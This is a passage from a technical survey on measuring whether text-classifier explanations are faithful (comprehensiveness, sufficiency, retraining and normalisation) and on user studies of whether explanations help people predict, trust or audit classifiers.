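CLARITY also takes extra computation. With BERT-large and texts of 512 tokens, selecting the passage took 27% of the time for each forward pass and 34% of peak memory. Larger encoders raised accuracy on AG News from 90.6% to 92.3% but selected passages less consistently during training. The largest took 3.5 times as long to train as DistilBERT. A sensible next experiment would be to train the concept layer on CEBaB's human labels for food, service, ambiance and noise, because this would give at least four concepts names that people could check.

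## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

Most tests of faithfulness change the part of the text that an explanation points to and measure how much the prediction changes. DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two standard measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in the ERASER benchmark. They proposed these as a first version and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. Later work has found several ways the scores mislead.

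### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let p(y | x) be the probability that a classifier gives its predicted label y for the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency gap = p(y | x) − p(y | r)

Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the whole hotel review, 0.40 without the sentence about the staff, and 0.85 for that sentence alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and the sufficiency gap is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and a small gap. Many papers call this gap "sufficiency", so lower is better, but others reverse its sign or rescale it so that higher is better.

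If a second sentence also praised the staff, removing the first might lower the probability only to 0.88, so comprehensiveness would fall to 0.02 while the gap stayed at 0.05. A small gap with low comprehensiveness therefore often means that the text repeats its evidence, and the rationale may still be correct.

Some papers combine the measures. Subtracting the gap from comprehensiveness leaves p(y | r) − p(y | x without r), which is 0.45 in the example. Brinner and Zarrieß add this difference to two measures of agreement with human marks to get an overall score. A method can then get a high overall score despite low faithfulness by picking words people find convincing, so the separate scores are more informative.

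Importance scores don't set a rationale length, so DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and average the resulting drops in probability. In a 200-word review, these are the top 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 words. If the probability drops by 0.01, 0.05, 0.14, 0.40 and 0.60, the sum is 1.20. Their formula also counts the step with nothing removed, so it divides by six and gives 0.20. Half of this score comes from removing half the review, which is far more text than most readers would accept as an explanation.

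### What the benchmark found in 2020

The next table shows comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap, in that order, for classifiers that combined BERT with a recurrent network.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
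| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME did best on both measures on all five datasets, while attention scores were hardly better than random ones on FEVER. On film reviews, however, attention agreed better than LIME with the words people had marked, so its explanations were more plausible but less faithful. The comparison favors LIME because it computes its scores by deleting words, much as the test does.

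On the two datasets with the longest documents, DeYoung and colleagues had to use older word embeddings instead of BERT. The classifiers performed poorly, and no method's comprehensiveness exceeded 0.05.

"ERASER: A Benchmark to Evaluate Rationalized NLP Models" does not report comprehensiveness or sufficiency for models that select a rationale before predicting, because it considers these models faithful by construction. The sufficiency gap would be of little use to a developer for such models anyway, since the predictor normally receives only the rationale. Other tests are needed to detect encoding, in which the model's choice of rationale words itself conveys the label.

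### Texts unlike the training data

Deleting words produces fragments that a classifier trained on whole texts has never processed. A common objection is that the probability may drop because the fragment is unfamiliar, even if the deleted words were unimportant. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a better argument because, for a given trained model, deleting the words did cause the drop.

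Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words, and measure a word's importance as the drop in probability when the mask token replaces it. Suppose the model gives "kind" a 0.95 probability of being "positive". If it gives the mask token 0.50, the word's importance is 0.45. If another training run gives the mask token 0.90, the importance is 0.05. The mask token never appeared in training, so the difference comes from the random starting values and other settings.

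The way words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy for ten training runs each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets. Accuracy was highest when they used the mask token or blocked attention to the hidden words. With BERT on SST-2, setting the embeddings to zero gave up to 10.5 points lower accuracy than using the mask token. Averaging over a language model's guesses for the missing words often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method.

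Hsia and colleagues show how much unfamiliar fragments can distort the scores. They trained a detector to tell whether an input was a full text, a rationale or a text without its rationale. For full texts, their program returned the original classifier's output. For rationales it gave the predicted label a probability of 1, and for the remaining text a probability of 0. On film reviews, this raised comprehensiveness for attention from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for the full reviews had not changed. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with this program, higher than the 0.38 LIME scored with the original classifier.

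Ordinary classifiers have no such detector. But a model trained to maximise these scores could learn similar behaviour, so the scores are poor evidence that a method trained on them is faithful.

### Retraining on the reduced texts

One remedy is to remove the highest-ranked words from every training and test text, train a new classifier, and see how far its accuracy falls. This method, called ROAR, makes the reduced texts familiar. It assumes that the new classifier can learn only from the words that remain, but the gaps may also reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) demonstrates this with images, where a retrained classifier can infer the class from the location of the missing pixels. For a class C, a reduced input x′ and a mask M, the information available to the new classifier is

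I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term is the information in the remaining content, and the second is the information in the mask. The third is the part of the mask's information that cannot be recovered from the reduced input. If the gaps are fully visible, the third term is zero. The new classifier then has 0.7 bits available if the remaining words carry 0.2 bits and the gaps carry 0.5 bits.

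In ROAR, this extra information keeps accuracy high after deletion, which makes a good explanation look bad. The reverse test keeps only the rationale and retrains, so the same information makes a selector that encodes the label look good. The last step of FRESH is a test of this kind, so high accuracy there does not rule out that the selector is encoding the label.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes ROAD, an image method that hides the mask by filling each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels. Blending words this way would produce new unnatural inputs. More fundamentally, retraining tests a new classifier, so it cannot establish whether an explanation was faithful to the original one. EVAL-X avoids the mask problem, but it is also separate from the classifier being explained.

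### Training the classifier to handle missing words

If a developer can still train the classifier, a better option is to add a copy of every training text, randomly reduced to 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. When Hase and colleagues did this, accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

Training classifiers on reduced texts also changed the faithfulness scores. Hase and colleagues tried random selections of words within a fixed computing budget and kept the one with the best score. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of the best selection was 0.56 for ordinary classifiers and 0.32 for those trained on reduced texts. They conclude that high scores are easier to find when the reduced texts are unfamiliar to the classifier. This training may also have made the classifiers rely on more words, which would lower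 comprehensiveness.

This random search had a smaller sufficiency gap than LIME in nine of ten comparisons, so LIME did well in ERASER partly because it was compared with weak methods.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, mask anywhere from 0% to 100% of the tokens in half of each training batch and leave the other half intact. They then test an importance method in three steps:

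1. Mask the top 10% of the tokens, recompute the importance scores on the masked text, and mask another 10%, until no words remain.
2. At each step, compare the network's internal values with those for randomly masked validation texts, to detect inputs that are still unusual.
3. Compare the classifier's performance with its performance when random tokens are masked. The importance method passes only if its own masking hurts more.

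Recomputing the scores after each removal deals with repeated evidence. If a text mentions the staff twice, removing the first remark makes the second important, so the procedure removes it next. But the procedure then tests the importance method, not the single explanation a user received. The statistical check can detect unusual inputs but can't prove that there are none. With RoBERTa on 16 datasets, methods that hide words were generally more faithful than gradient-based ones.

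Both approaches assume that the developer can fine-tune the classifier before deploying it. Fine-tuning a classifier already in use creates a new model that may rely on different words.

### Why scores from two models are not comparable

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses two small linear models to show that comprehensiveness depends on the model as well as the explanation. The weights of a linear model are a perfect explanation of it. Both models have four inputs, all equal to 1, and an output of 1. The first model's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

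Removing the first model's inputs one at a time, most important first, lowers its output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output drops by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model scores better only because it relies mostly on one input.

The effect is large in real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score:

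normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removing the words, which is about 479 million orders for a 12-word text. A search that keeps only the five most promising orders at each step took about a minute for 100 words and ten minutes for 512 tokens on a data-centre GPU. On AG News, the search had to keep 1,000 orders instead of five.

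Across 12 classifiers and eight importance methods, rescaling mostly preserved the ranking of methods within one classifier but often changed the ranking of classifiers. On longer Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between original and rescaled sufficiency scores was 0.97 for methods and 0.47 for classifiers. A developer comparing explanations of a single model can usually skip rescaling. Rescaling doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar fragments, because the limits used for rescaling are computed from the same kind of fragments.

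Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that compared unnormalised scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. Brinner and Zarrieß's single-transformer model scored much higher on comprehensiveness than the 2016 design, but the same caution applies because some of that lead may reflect how many words each model uses.

### When the measures disagree

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different explanations, even for one model. Suppose the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 on the full text. With rationale A alone the probability is 0.90, and with A removed it is 0.88. With rationale B alone it is 0.70, and with B removed it is 0.60. A has the smaller sufficiency gap (0 against 0.20), but B has the higher comprehensiveness (0.30 against 0.02).

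Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures. The third, infidelity, compares the change predicted by importance scores with the actual change. They argue that highlighted words are ambiguous by themselves. A reader can take them to mean "the prediction depends on these words" or "these words are enough for the prediction", and each claim needs its own test.

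The choice between comprehensiveness and sufficiency can depend on the explanation's intended use. Shanklin and colleagues discuss US lenders, who must give rejected applicants every principal reason for the decision. This rule seems to favour comprehensiveness, because a sufficient explanation could omit a second reason that would also have led to rejection.

Turning importance scores into a rationale requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the result too. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) also uses "soft" versions of both measures, which need no cut-off because they alter each token according to its weight. Text with partly altered tokens may be even less natural than text with missing tokens.

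### Faithfulness on unfamiliar kinds of text

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected explanations to become less faithful when a classifier processes text unlike its training data. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, they trained BERT classifiers on six review datasets and tested each one on its own dataset and two others. They compared five importance methods with random scores. The table shows comprehensiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepLift compares the network's activations with those for a blank input, and scaled attention multiplies attention weights by their gradients.

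| Trained on | Tested on | Classification F1 | Random | DeepLift | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Yelp | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Amazon, instruments | Amazon, instruments | 71.5 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Amazon, instruments | Amazon, pantry | 68.2 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

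The Yelp classifier was less accurate on the other datasets, yet DeepLift's comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.21 and 0.23. The random baseline rose just as much, leaving DeepLift's lead at 0.04, so the higher scores reflect predictions that are easier to disturb. On pantry products, DeepLift did worse than the random baseline. Scaled attention beat the baseline in every setting, in some by a wide margin.

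Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend always reporting a random baseline, which takes almost no effort. It is useful on familiar text too, because the highest and lowest possible scores also vary from text to text.

They also tested models that predict from a rationale. Bastings and colleagues' model did not perform significantly differently from a recurrent network given the full text in 9 of 12 out-of-domain tests, and the same was true of FRESH and full-text BERT in 5 of 12. With only five runs per model, these results don't establish that the rationale models are as good as the full-text ones. Some losses were large. When trained on Yelp and tested on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, FRESH with scaled attention had an F1 of 59.3, compared with 86.8 for the full-text classifier.

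Faithfulness scores did not reliably predict which importance method would work best in FRESH. Only four of 36 correlations were significant, although each was based on only a few methods. A developer choosing an importance method for FRESH should therefore train the final predictor with each candidate.

### Does high sufficiency make a rationale useful for training?

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) measured the sufficiency of rationales marked by people. They expected that if the marked words alone supported the correct label, a model would find those words easily and benefit from learning about them. They tested this on 14 tasks from six datasets, some of which had several versions. They trained each of four models with 110 to 160 million parameters (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) three times per task.

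In one experiment, the models learned to pick out the marked words. In the other, an extra loss pushed the attention weights in the last layer towards those words while the model learned to classify. The extra loss improved the average F1 on only six to eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. BERT gained most clearly at recognising arguments on unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

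Across datasets, sufficiency did not correlate with the ability to find the marked words, and it did not reliably predict the benefit from the extra loss. For BERT, a smaller sufficiency gap went with a larger benefit, but the correlation of −0.49 was based on six datasets and was not significant (p = 0.33).

For individual texts, Kamp and colleagues found the opposite of what they expected. On the task where the extra loss had helped BERT most, the model trained with it was 62 percentage points more accurate on the tenth of texts with the largest gaps than on the tenth with the smallest. On the task where the loss had helped least, the difference was 15 points. They conclude that sufficiency measures the influence of the surrounding words, and suggest calling it "contextual impact".

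Part of this pattern arises because the gap is calculated from the probability of the correct label. In a two-class task, that probability starts below 0.50 for a text the model misclassifies, so the gap can't exceed 0.50, while a correctly classified text can have a gap close to 1. The study is still good evidence against using sufficiency to decide which human rationales to train on, at least for small models.

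### Changing a concept

Concept explanations need a similar test, but a concept such as "good service" may not correspond to particular words that can be deleted. One option is to set the concept's value to zero inside the model and measure how much the prediction changes. Le Bail and colleagues (2025) compared methods this way and found that the ranking of methods depended on the classifier. This test shows whether the model uses the value, but not whether the value measures what the concept's name describes, as the control model of Ranjbar and colleagues (2026) illustrates. Setting a value to zero can also create combinations of values that no real text produces, much as deleting words creates unnatural fragments.

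The other option is to change the text. For CEBaB, the 2022 collection of restaurant reviews, people rewrote reviews to change one aspect and keep the rest as similar as possible. In an invented example, an editor changes "The food was excellent, but our waiter ignored us" to "The food was excellent, and our waiter looked after us", and the classifier's probability of a positive rating rises from 0.45 to 0.80. The measured effect of service is 0.35. If the concept explanation predicts an effect of 0.10, its error is 0.25.

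Both versions are natural texts, so this test avoids unfamiliar fragments. It also checks whether the concept is named correctly, because an edit to the service should change the service score but not the food score. It assumes that the editor changed only one aspect, which is hard when a remark such as "we waited an hour for cold soup" concerns both food and service. De Santis and colleagues and Bailleux and colleagues already use CEBaB to measure accuracy, so the edited pairs would be a natural next test for their models.

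### An order for testing one model

A failed test can rule out a claim about an explanation, but passing doesn't prove the claim, because each test checks for only one possible fault. The tests below start with those that determine whether later scores are meaningful.

1. **Hide random words.** Measure accuracy at every rationale length to be tested. If it stays high, missing text alone can't explain large drops in the later tests. If it collapses, try another way of hiding words or, if the classifier can still change, fine-tune it on masked texts.
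2. **Compare with random rationales.** Give them the same length and number of fragments as the real ones. If the real rationales do no better, the scores offer no evidence of faithfulness.
3. **Compute both measures at several lengths.** A large sufficiency gap rules out the claim that the rationale is enough for the prediction. If comprehensiveness is low but the gap is small, remove similar passages too before rejecting the rationale. Normalise the scores before comparing them with another model's.
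4. **Test a trained selector for encoding.** If accuracy falls sharply under EVAL-X, and EVAL-X handles texts of that length well, the selected words alone do not account for the original accuracy.
5. **Edit words outside the rationale.** Replace "spotless" with "dusty" in the full hotel review. If the service label changes, the rationale is not a complete account of what the classifier used.
6. **Edit one concept at a time.** If the concept's score doesn't respond, or unrelated scores do, its name is wrong or too broad. If the score changes but the prediction does not, the concept had little influence on that text. Leakage needs its own tests.
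7. **Repeat the first three steps on text from each new source.** If the lead over random rationales disappears, the earlier results do not apply there, even if the raw scores have risen.

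## Whether the explanations help people

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader. People may use an explanation to predict what a classifier will do, decide whether to accept its answer, find its errors or train a better version. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with another, so each task needs its own experiments.

### Predicting the classifier's output

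Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output on new texts. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the test. In a second task, they predicted how an edit to an input would affect the output. The researchers balanced the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, so the students could not succeed by guessing the true label.

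Before seeing the explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs on film reviews. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, and a combination of four kinds of explanation raised it by 3.8. No change on text was statistically significant, but the margins of error were 9 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. The students rated the combined explanations among the best, but their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them with edited inputs.

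*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) reports a similar test, in which crowd workers saw explanations for 40 film reviews and then predicted the classifier's output on 20 others. They were right 68% of the time after seeing LIME's explanations, 69% after attention-based ones and 75% after random ones. Zheng and colleagues' participants also struggled to guess which words a selector would pick. ECO-Concept's explanations did help people predict its output, but partly because they revealed the answer.

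Some researchers save money by replacing human participants with a language model. In the ConSim test, the language model receives sample texts with the classifier's predictions, with or without concept explanations, and then predicts the classifier's output on other texts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can succeed at this without using the explanations. Its success is therefore poor evidence that the explanations would help a person.

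### Deciding whether to accept an answer

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) defines overreliance as a person's failure to correct a wrong AI prediction. A person can overrely on an AI and still have high accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time, someone who accepts every answer is also right 80% of the time but catches none of its mistakes.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and overreliance separately. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether short messages praised a student effectively. Each person judged 20 messages under each of five conditions, and GPT-4's label was right for 16 of the 20. The highlights marked the words that GPT-4 identified as good praise. The table combines both groups.

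| Support | Accuracy | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 52.6% | 23.7% |
| Label | 72.3% | 70.8% | 17.0% |
| Label and highlights | 73.5% | 72.4% | 15.0% |
| Label and written reasons | 73.7% | 77.4% | 13.5% |
| Label, highlights and written reasons | 74.9% | 77.9% | 12.1% |

Without any help, people misjudged half of the messages that GPT-4 got wrong, and they misjudged far more when they saw its wrong label. Highlights had no significant effect on either kind of error. Written reasons made people more likely to follow GPT-4 whether it was right or wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Neither kind of explanation raised accuracy significantly, and people's accuracy stayed below GPT-4's own 80% in every condition. People spent about 6 to 7 seconds on each message with the label alone and 11 to 13 seconds with highlights.

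With highlights, the tutors followed fewer wrong labels than the other participants but were less accurate overall (70.7% against 76.2%). They were less accurate because they rejected correct labels twice as often as the others did, and correct labels were four times as common as wrong ones. If the AI had been less accurate, the tutors might have done better than the others.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment on detecting deception. Explanations could improve both performance and reliance, but people and AI together did not achieve complementarity (doing better than either alone).

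Explanations seem more helpful when they make an answer easier to check. In a fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged claims on which the AI had low confidence. When the AI's judgement was correct, showing only its evidence and search results raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3%. When the AI was wrong, showing this material did not reduce accuracy. Displays that led people to over-rely on the AI helped most when it was right and hurt most when it was wrong.

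*Show me the evidence* (2026) also found no increase in overreliance from explanations that quoted the evidence and described how it supported the verdict. It warns that a selective quotation could still be very persuasive. Sun reports that 208 participants in a fact-checking study followed 73% of the correct advice and 36% of the incorrect advice. Nearly two thirds opened both source documents for every claim, and results might be worse among busy users who read only the highlighted text. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people relied on AI answers more when given explanations written by a language model than when given only the source document.

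### Concept bottlenecks as decision support

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) reported two experiments in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on about eight of them. The email model used six concepts, such as time pressure and a request to reply.

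The researchers randomly assigned most participants to one of four kinds of support, but used the last 151 people recruited for the bird experiment to balance the groups. The table shows the participants' accuracy.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

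For emails, the odds of a correct answer were 1.44 times as high with only the label as with no support, 1.75 times as high with fixed concepts and 1.65 times as high with changeable ones. The differences among the three kinds of AI support were not significant. But when the model was wrong, participants judged 68% of the emails correctly with fixed concepts, compared with 55% with only the label. The corrected p-value for this result was 0.047, so it needs repeating.

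Changing concepts didn't improve accuracy on emails. Participants were right 82% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 83% when they changed none, although they were more likely to change wrongly detected concepts (22%) than correctly detected ones (9%). With birds, accuracy was 88% when participants changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding these people raised accuracy in the bird experiment to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. However, the people who used the feature may have been more motivated.

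The email concepts were harder to judge. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 74% of the email labels, compared with 90% for birds. The display also showed each concept only as present or absent, while the model used the strength of each detection as well, so two emails with identical displays could get different labels. A developer who wants people to correct concepts should choose ones that users can recognise reliably, and show every value that affects the prediction.

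### Finding a classifier's errors

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 crowd workers to edit hotel reviews so that classifiers changed their predictions of which were genuine and which were fake, without changing what the reviews meant. Such edits expose weaknesses in a classifier. The workers were allowed to change "My husband and I" to "We", for instance, but not to invent a complaint. They practised on 20 reviews with explanations and live predictions, and after every two practice reviews they edited one test review without explanations. The table shows the results for BERT.

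| Explanation during practice | Output guessed correctly | Predictions changed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from a linear model | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

Arora and colleagues obtained the last two explanations by training a linear model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 more reviews. The list contained the 20 words with the largest weights for each class. It clearly helped the workers change BERT's predictions, though not guess them. This may be because changing a prediction requires knowing only a few words that matter, while guessing it requires knowing how all the words combine. A list of words that matter across many texts may therefore be a better starting point for an audit than highlights on single texts.

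Word-importance scores can also show that a classifier relies on a group attribute such as gender. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, trained occupation classifiers on biographies in which every nurse was a woman and every surgeon a man. The standard classifier's F1 for male nurses was zero. In the scores, "she" and "her" counted towards "nurse" and "he" counted against it. Replacing names and gendered words with neutral ones raised the F1 to 61.5. However, the researchers had planted this fault themselves, so they knew what to look for.

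### Training on human rationales

Human rationales could improve a classifier by teaching it which words matter. *What to Learn, and How* tested this with BERT on three datasets. On MultiRC, BERT classified 68% of examples correctly from the full text and 74% from the human rationales alone. Training a selector to imitate the rationales in the usual way, by treating every marked word as equally important, lowered accuracy slightly, even though the MultiRC result suggests that imitation should help.

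Some human rationales leave out context that the model needs. For example, for the false claim that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros., the rationale omitted the sentence saying that it belongs to the Wanda Group. On MultiRC, BERT answered incorrectly when given 26% of the human rationales. It answered 27% of those cases correctly when given the full text, so the rationale did harm in those cases. The 26% may overstate the problem, because this BERT model had not been trained on fragments of text.

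Other rationales give away the label through the way people marked them. Annotators of e-SNLI received different instructions depending on the label they had chosen. BERT classified the rationales almost perfectly after also training on them, probably because it had learned these differences. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) describes a simpler case, in which annotators highlighted personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. A comment without an attack has no highlights, so an empty rationale reveals its label. A selector doesn't see the label, so it can't reproduce such clues unless it first predicts the label.

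The 2021 researchers also found that missing words did more harm than extra ones. On MultiRC, the rationales remained better than the full text until about 40% of their words were removed. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. The new training methods therefore penalised omissions more heavily, selected whole sentences, or marked the important words without hiding the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent.

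| Dataset | BERT, full text | Usual rationale training | Best new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

The gain on e-SNLI was not significant. The other two gains are probably somewhat overstated, because each comes from the best of 72 versions. All three winning versions also let the predictor process words outside the rationale, so there is no guarantee that it used only the rationale. Ignoring insufficient rationales during training did not help, perhaps because it left too few examples. In Paranjape and colleagues' design, human rationales even made the model more vulnerable to inserted misleading text.

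### Trading accuracy for plausibility

Developers can also train on human rationales to make explanations more plausible, and accept some loss of accuracy. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, combine two losses:

total loss = w₁ × classification loss + w₂ × rationale loss, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The rationale loss is low when the words people marked get a higher score for the correct class than random words from the same text. Suppose the marked words score 2 and two random selections score 1 and 0. The loss is then −ln(e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰)) = 0.41. Raising the marked words' score to 3 lowers the loss to 0.17.

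A model is one of the best compromises if no other model improves one loss without worsening the other. These models form the Pareto frontier. Resck and colleagues trace it with NISE, a method that computes each new pair of weights from two models already found. Suppose model A has losses of 0.30 for classification and 0.90 for rationales, while B has 0.60 and 0.40. With weights of w₁ = 0.625 for classification and w₂ = 0.375 for rationales, both have a total loss of 0.525. Training with these weights might produce model C, with losses of 0.40 and 0.55 and a total of 0.456. The method then repeats this step between A and C and between C and B. NISE requires losses without misleading local minima, so the researchers trained only the final layer of each neural network.

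They traced 30 models for detecting hate speech with DistilBERT. The original classifier was 84.8% accurate. The compromise they selected had a w₁ of 0.20 and was 0.8 points less accurate, making about eight more mistakes per 1,000 posts. A score for how well LIME ranks the marked words above the others rose by 1.1 points, from about 81 to 82 out of 100. The ranking had already been perfect for about half of the posts, and the rest gained 3.3 points on average. The sufficiency gap shrank by 0.25, perhaps partly because the model had trained on fragments, and comprehensiveness fell by 0.03.

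For most developers, that would be a poor trade-off unless the better explanations demonstrably helped someone. The trade-off varies by model and dataset, though. A simpler linear classifier lost 9.4 points of accuracy and gained 7.0 in plausibility on the same data, while a small BERT model improved slightly on both for film reviews. Resck and colleagues picked these trade-offs by eye from the test results, so a developer should choose on validation data and expect somewhat worse results.

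### Fairness and the quality of rationales

Brandl and colleagues also tested whether better rationales go with fairer predictions. They trained models on biographies from five medical professions and on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They measured fairness by how similar the F1 scores were for men and women in the biographies, and for cases against Eastern European and other states in the court data. In the table, the gap is the difference between the two groups' F1 scores, in points. Recall is the percentage of words (for biographies) or paragraphs (for court cases) in the reference rationale that the model also ranked highest.

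| Model | Biographies: gap | Biographies: recall | Court cases: gap | Court cases: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 2.0 | 52.0 | 0.2 | 48.8 |
| 2016 design | 1.7 | 45.7 | 0.6 | 57.1 |
| With complement predictor | 3.1 | 44.3 | 2.5 | 54.0 |
| A2R | 3.0 | 50.7 | 0.8 | 50.9 |
| Penalty on overconfidence | 1.0 | 49.4 | 2.9 | 49.9 |

Methods with better agreement did not have smaller gaps. On the court cases, the 2016 design had the highest recall but a larger gap than the standard classifier. The penalty on overconfidence, which is meant to improve fairness, had the smallest gap on biographies. On court cases it had one of the largest, although it raised the F1 of both groups.

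Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explanation quality are independent, but their experiment could have missed a weak relationship because it used eight or nine models per dataset and only 100 biographies with human marks. It is still a good reason not to treat plausible rationales as evidence of fairness, which a developer has to check by comparing the groups directly.

### What agreement with human highlights is worth

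Agreement with human highlights is weak evidence that an explanation is useful, because measuring it doesn't involve anyone using the explanation. The highlighted words may not be enough for the model to predict the label, or they may reveal the label, and the classifier may have relied on something else. Brandl and Eberle also cite earlier work in which people did not necessarily prefer human-written explanations to those written by language models. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer can also make the mistake harder to notice.

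Resck and colleagues nevertheless argue for pursuing plausibility, as long as training changes the classifier's reasoning and not the method that explains it. If two explanations are equally faithful, the one closer to human reasoning should be easier to understand. Agreement is also easy to measure once people have marked some texts, so a developer can check every new version of a model without another user study.

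Low agreement with the annotators is often more informative than high agreement. If faithful explanations of the service label keep highlighting "spotless", the classifier is using either a spurious feature or evidence that the annotators missed. The developer can usually tell which by reading a sample of those reviews.
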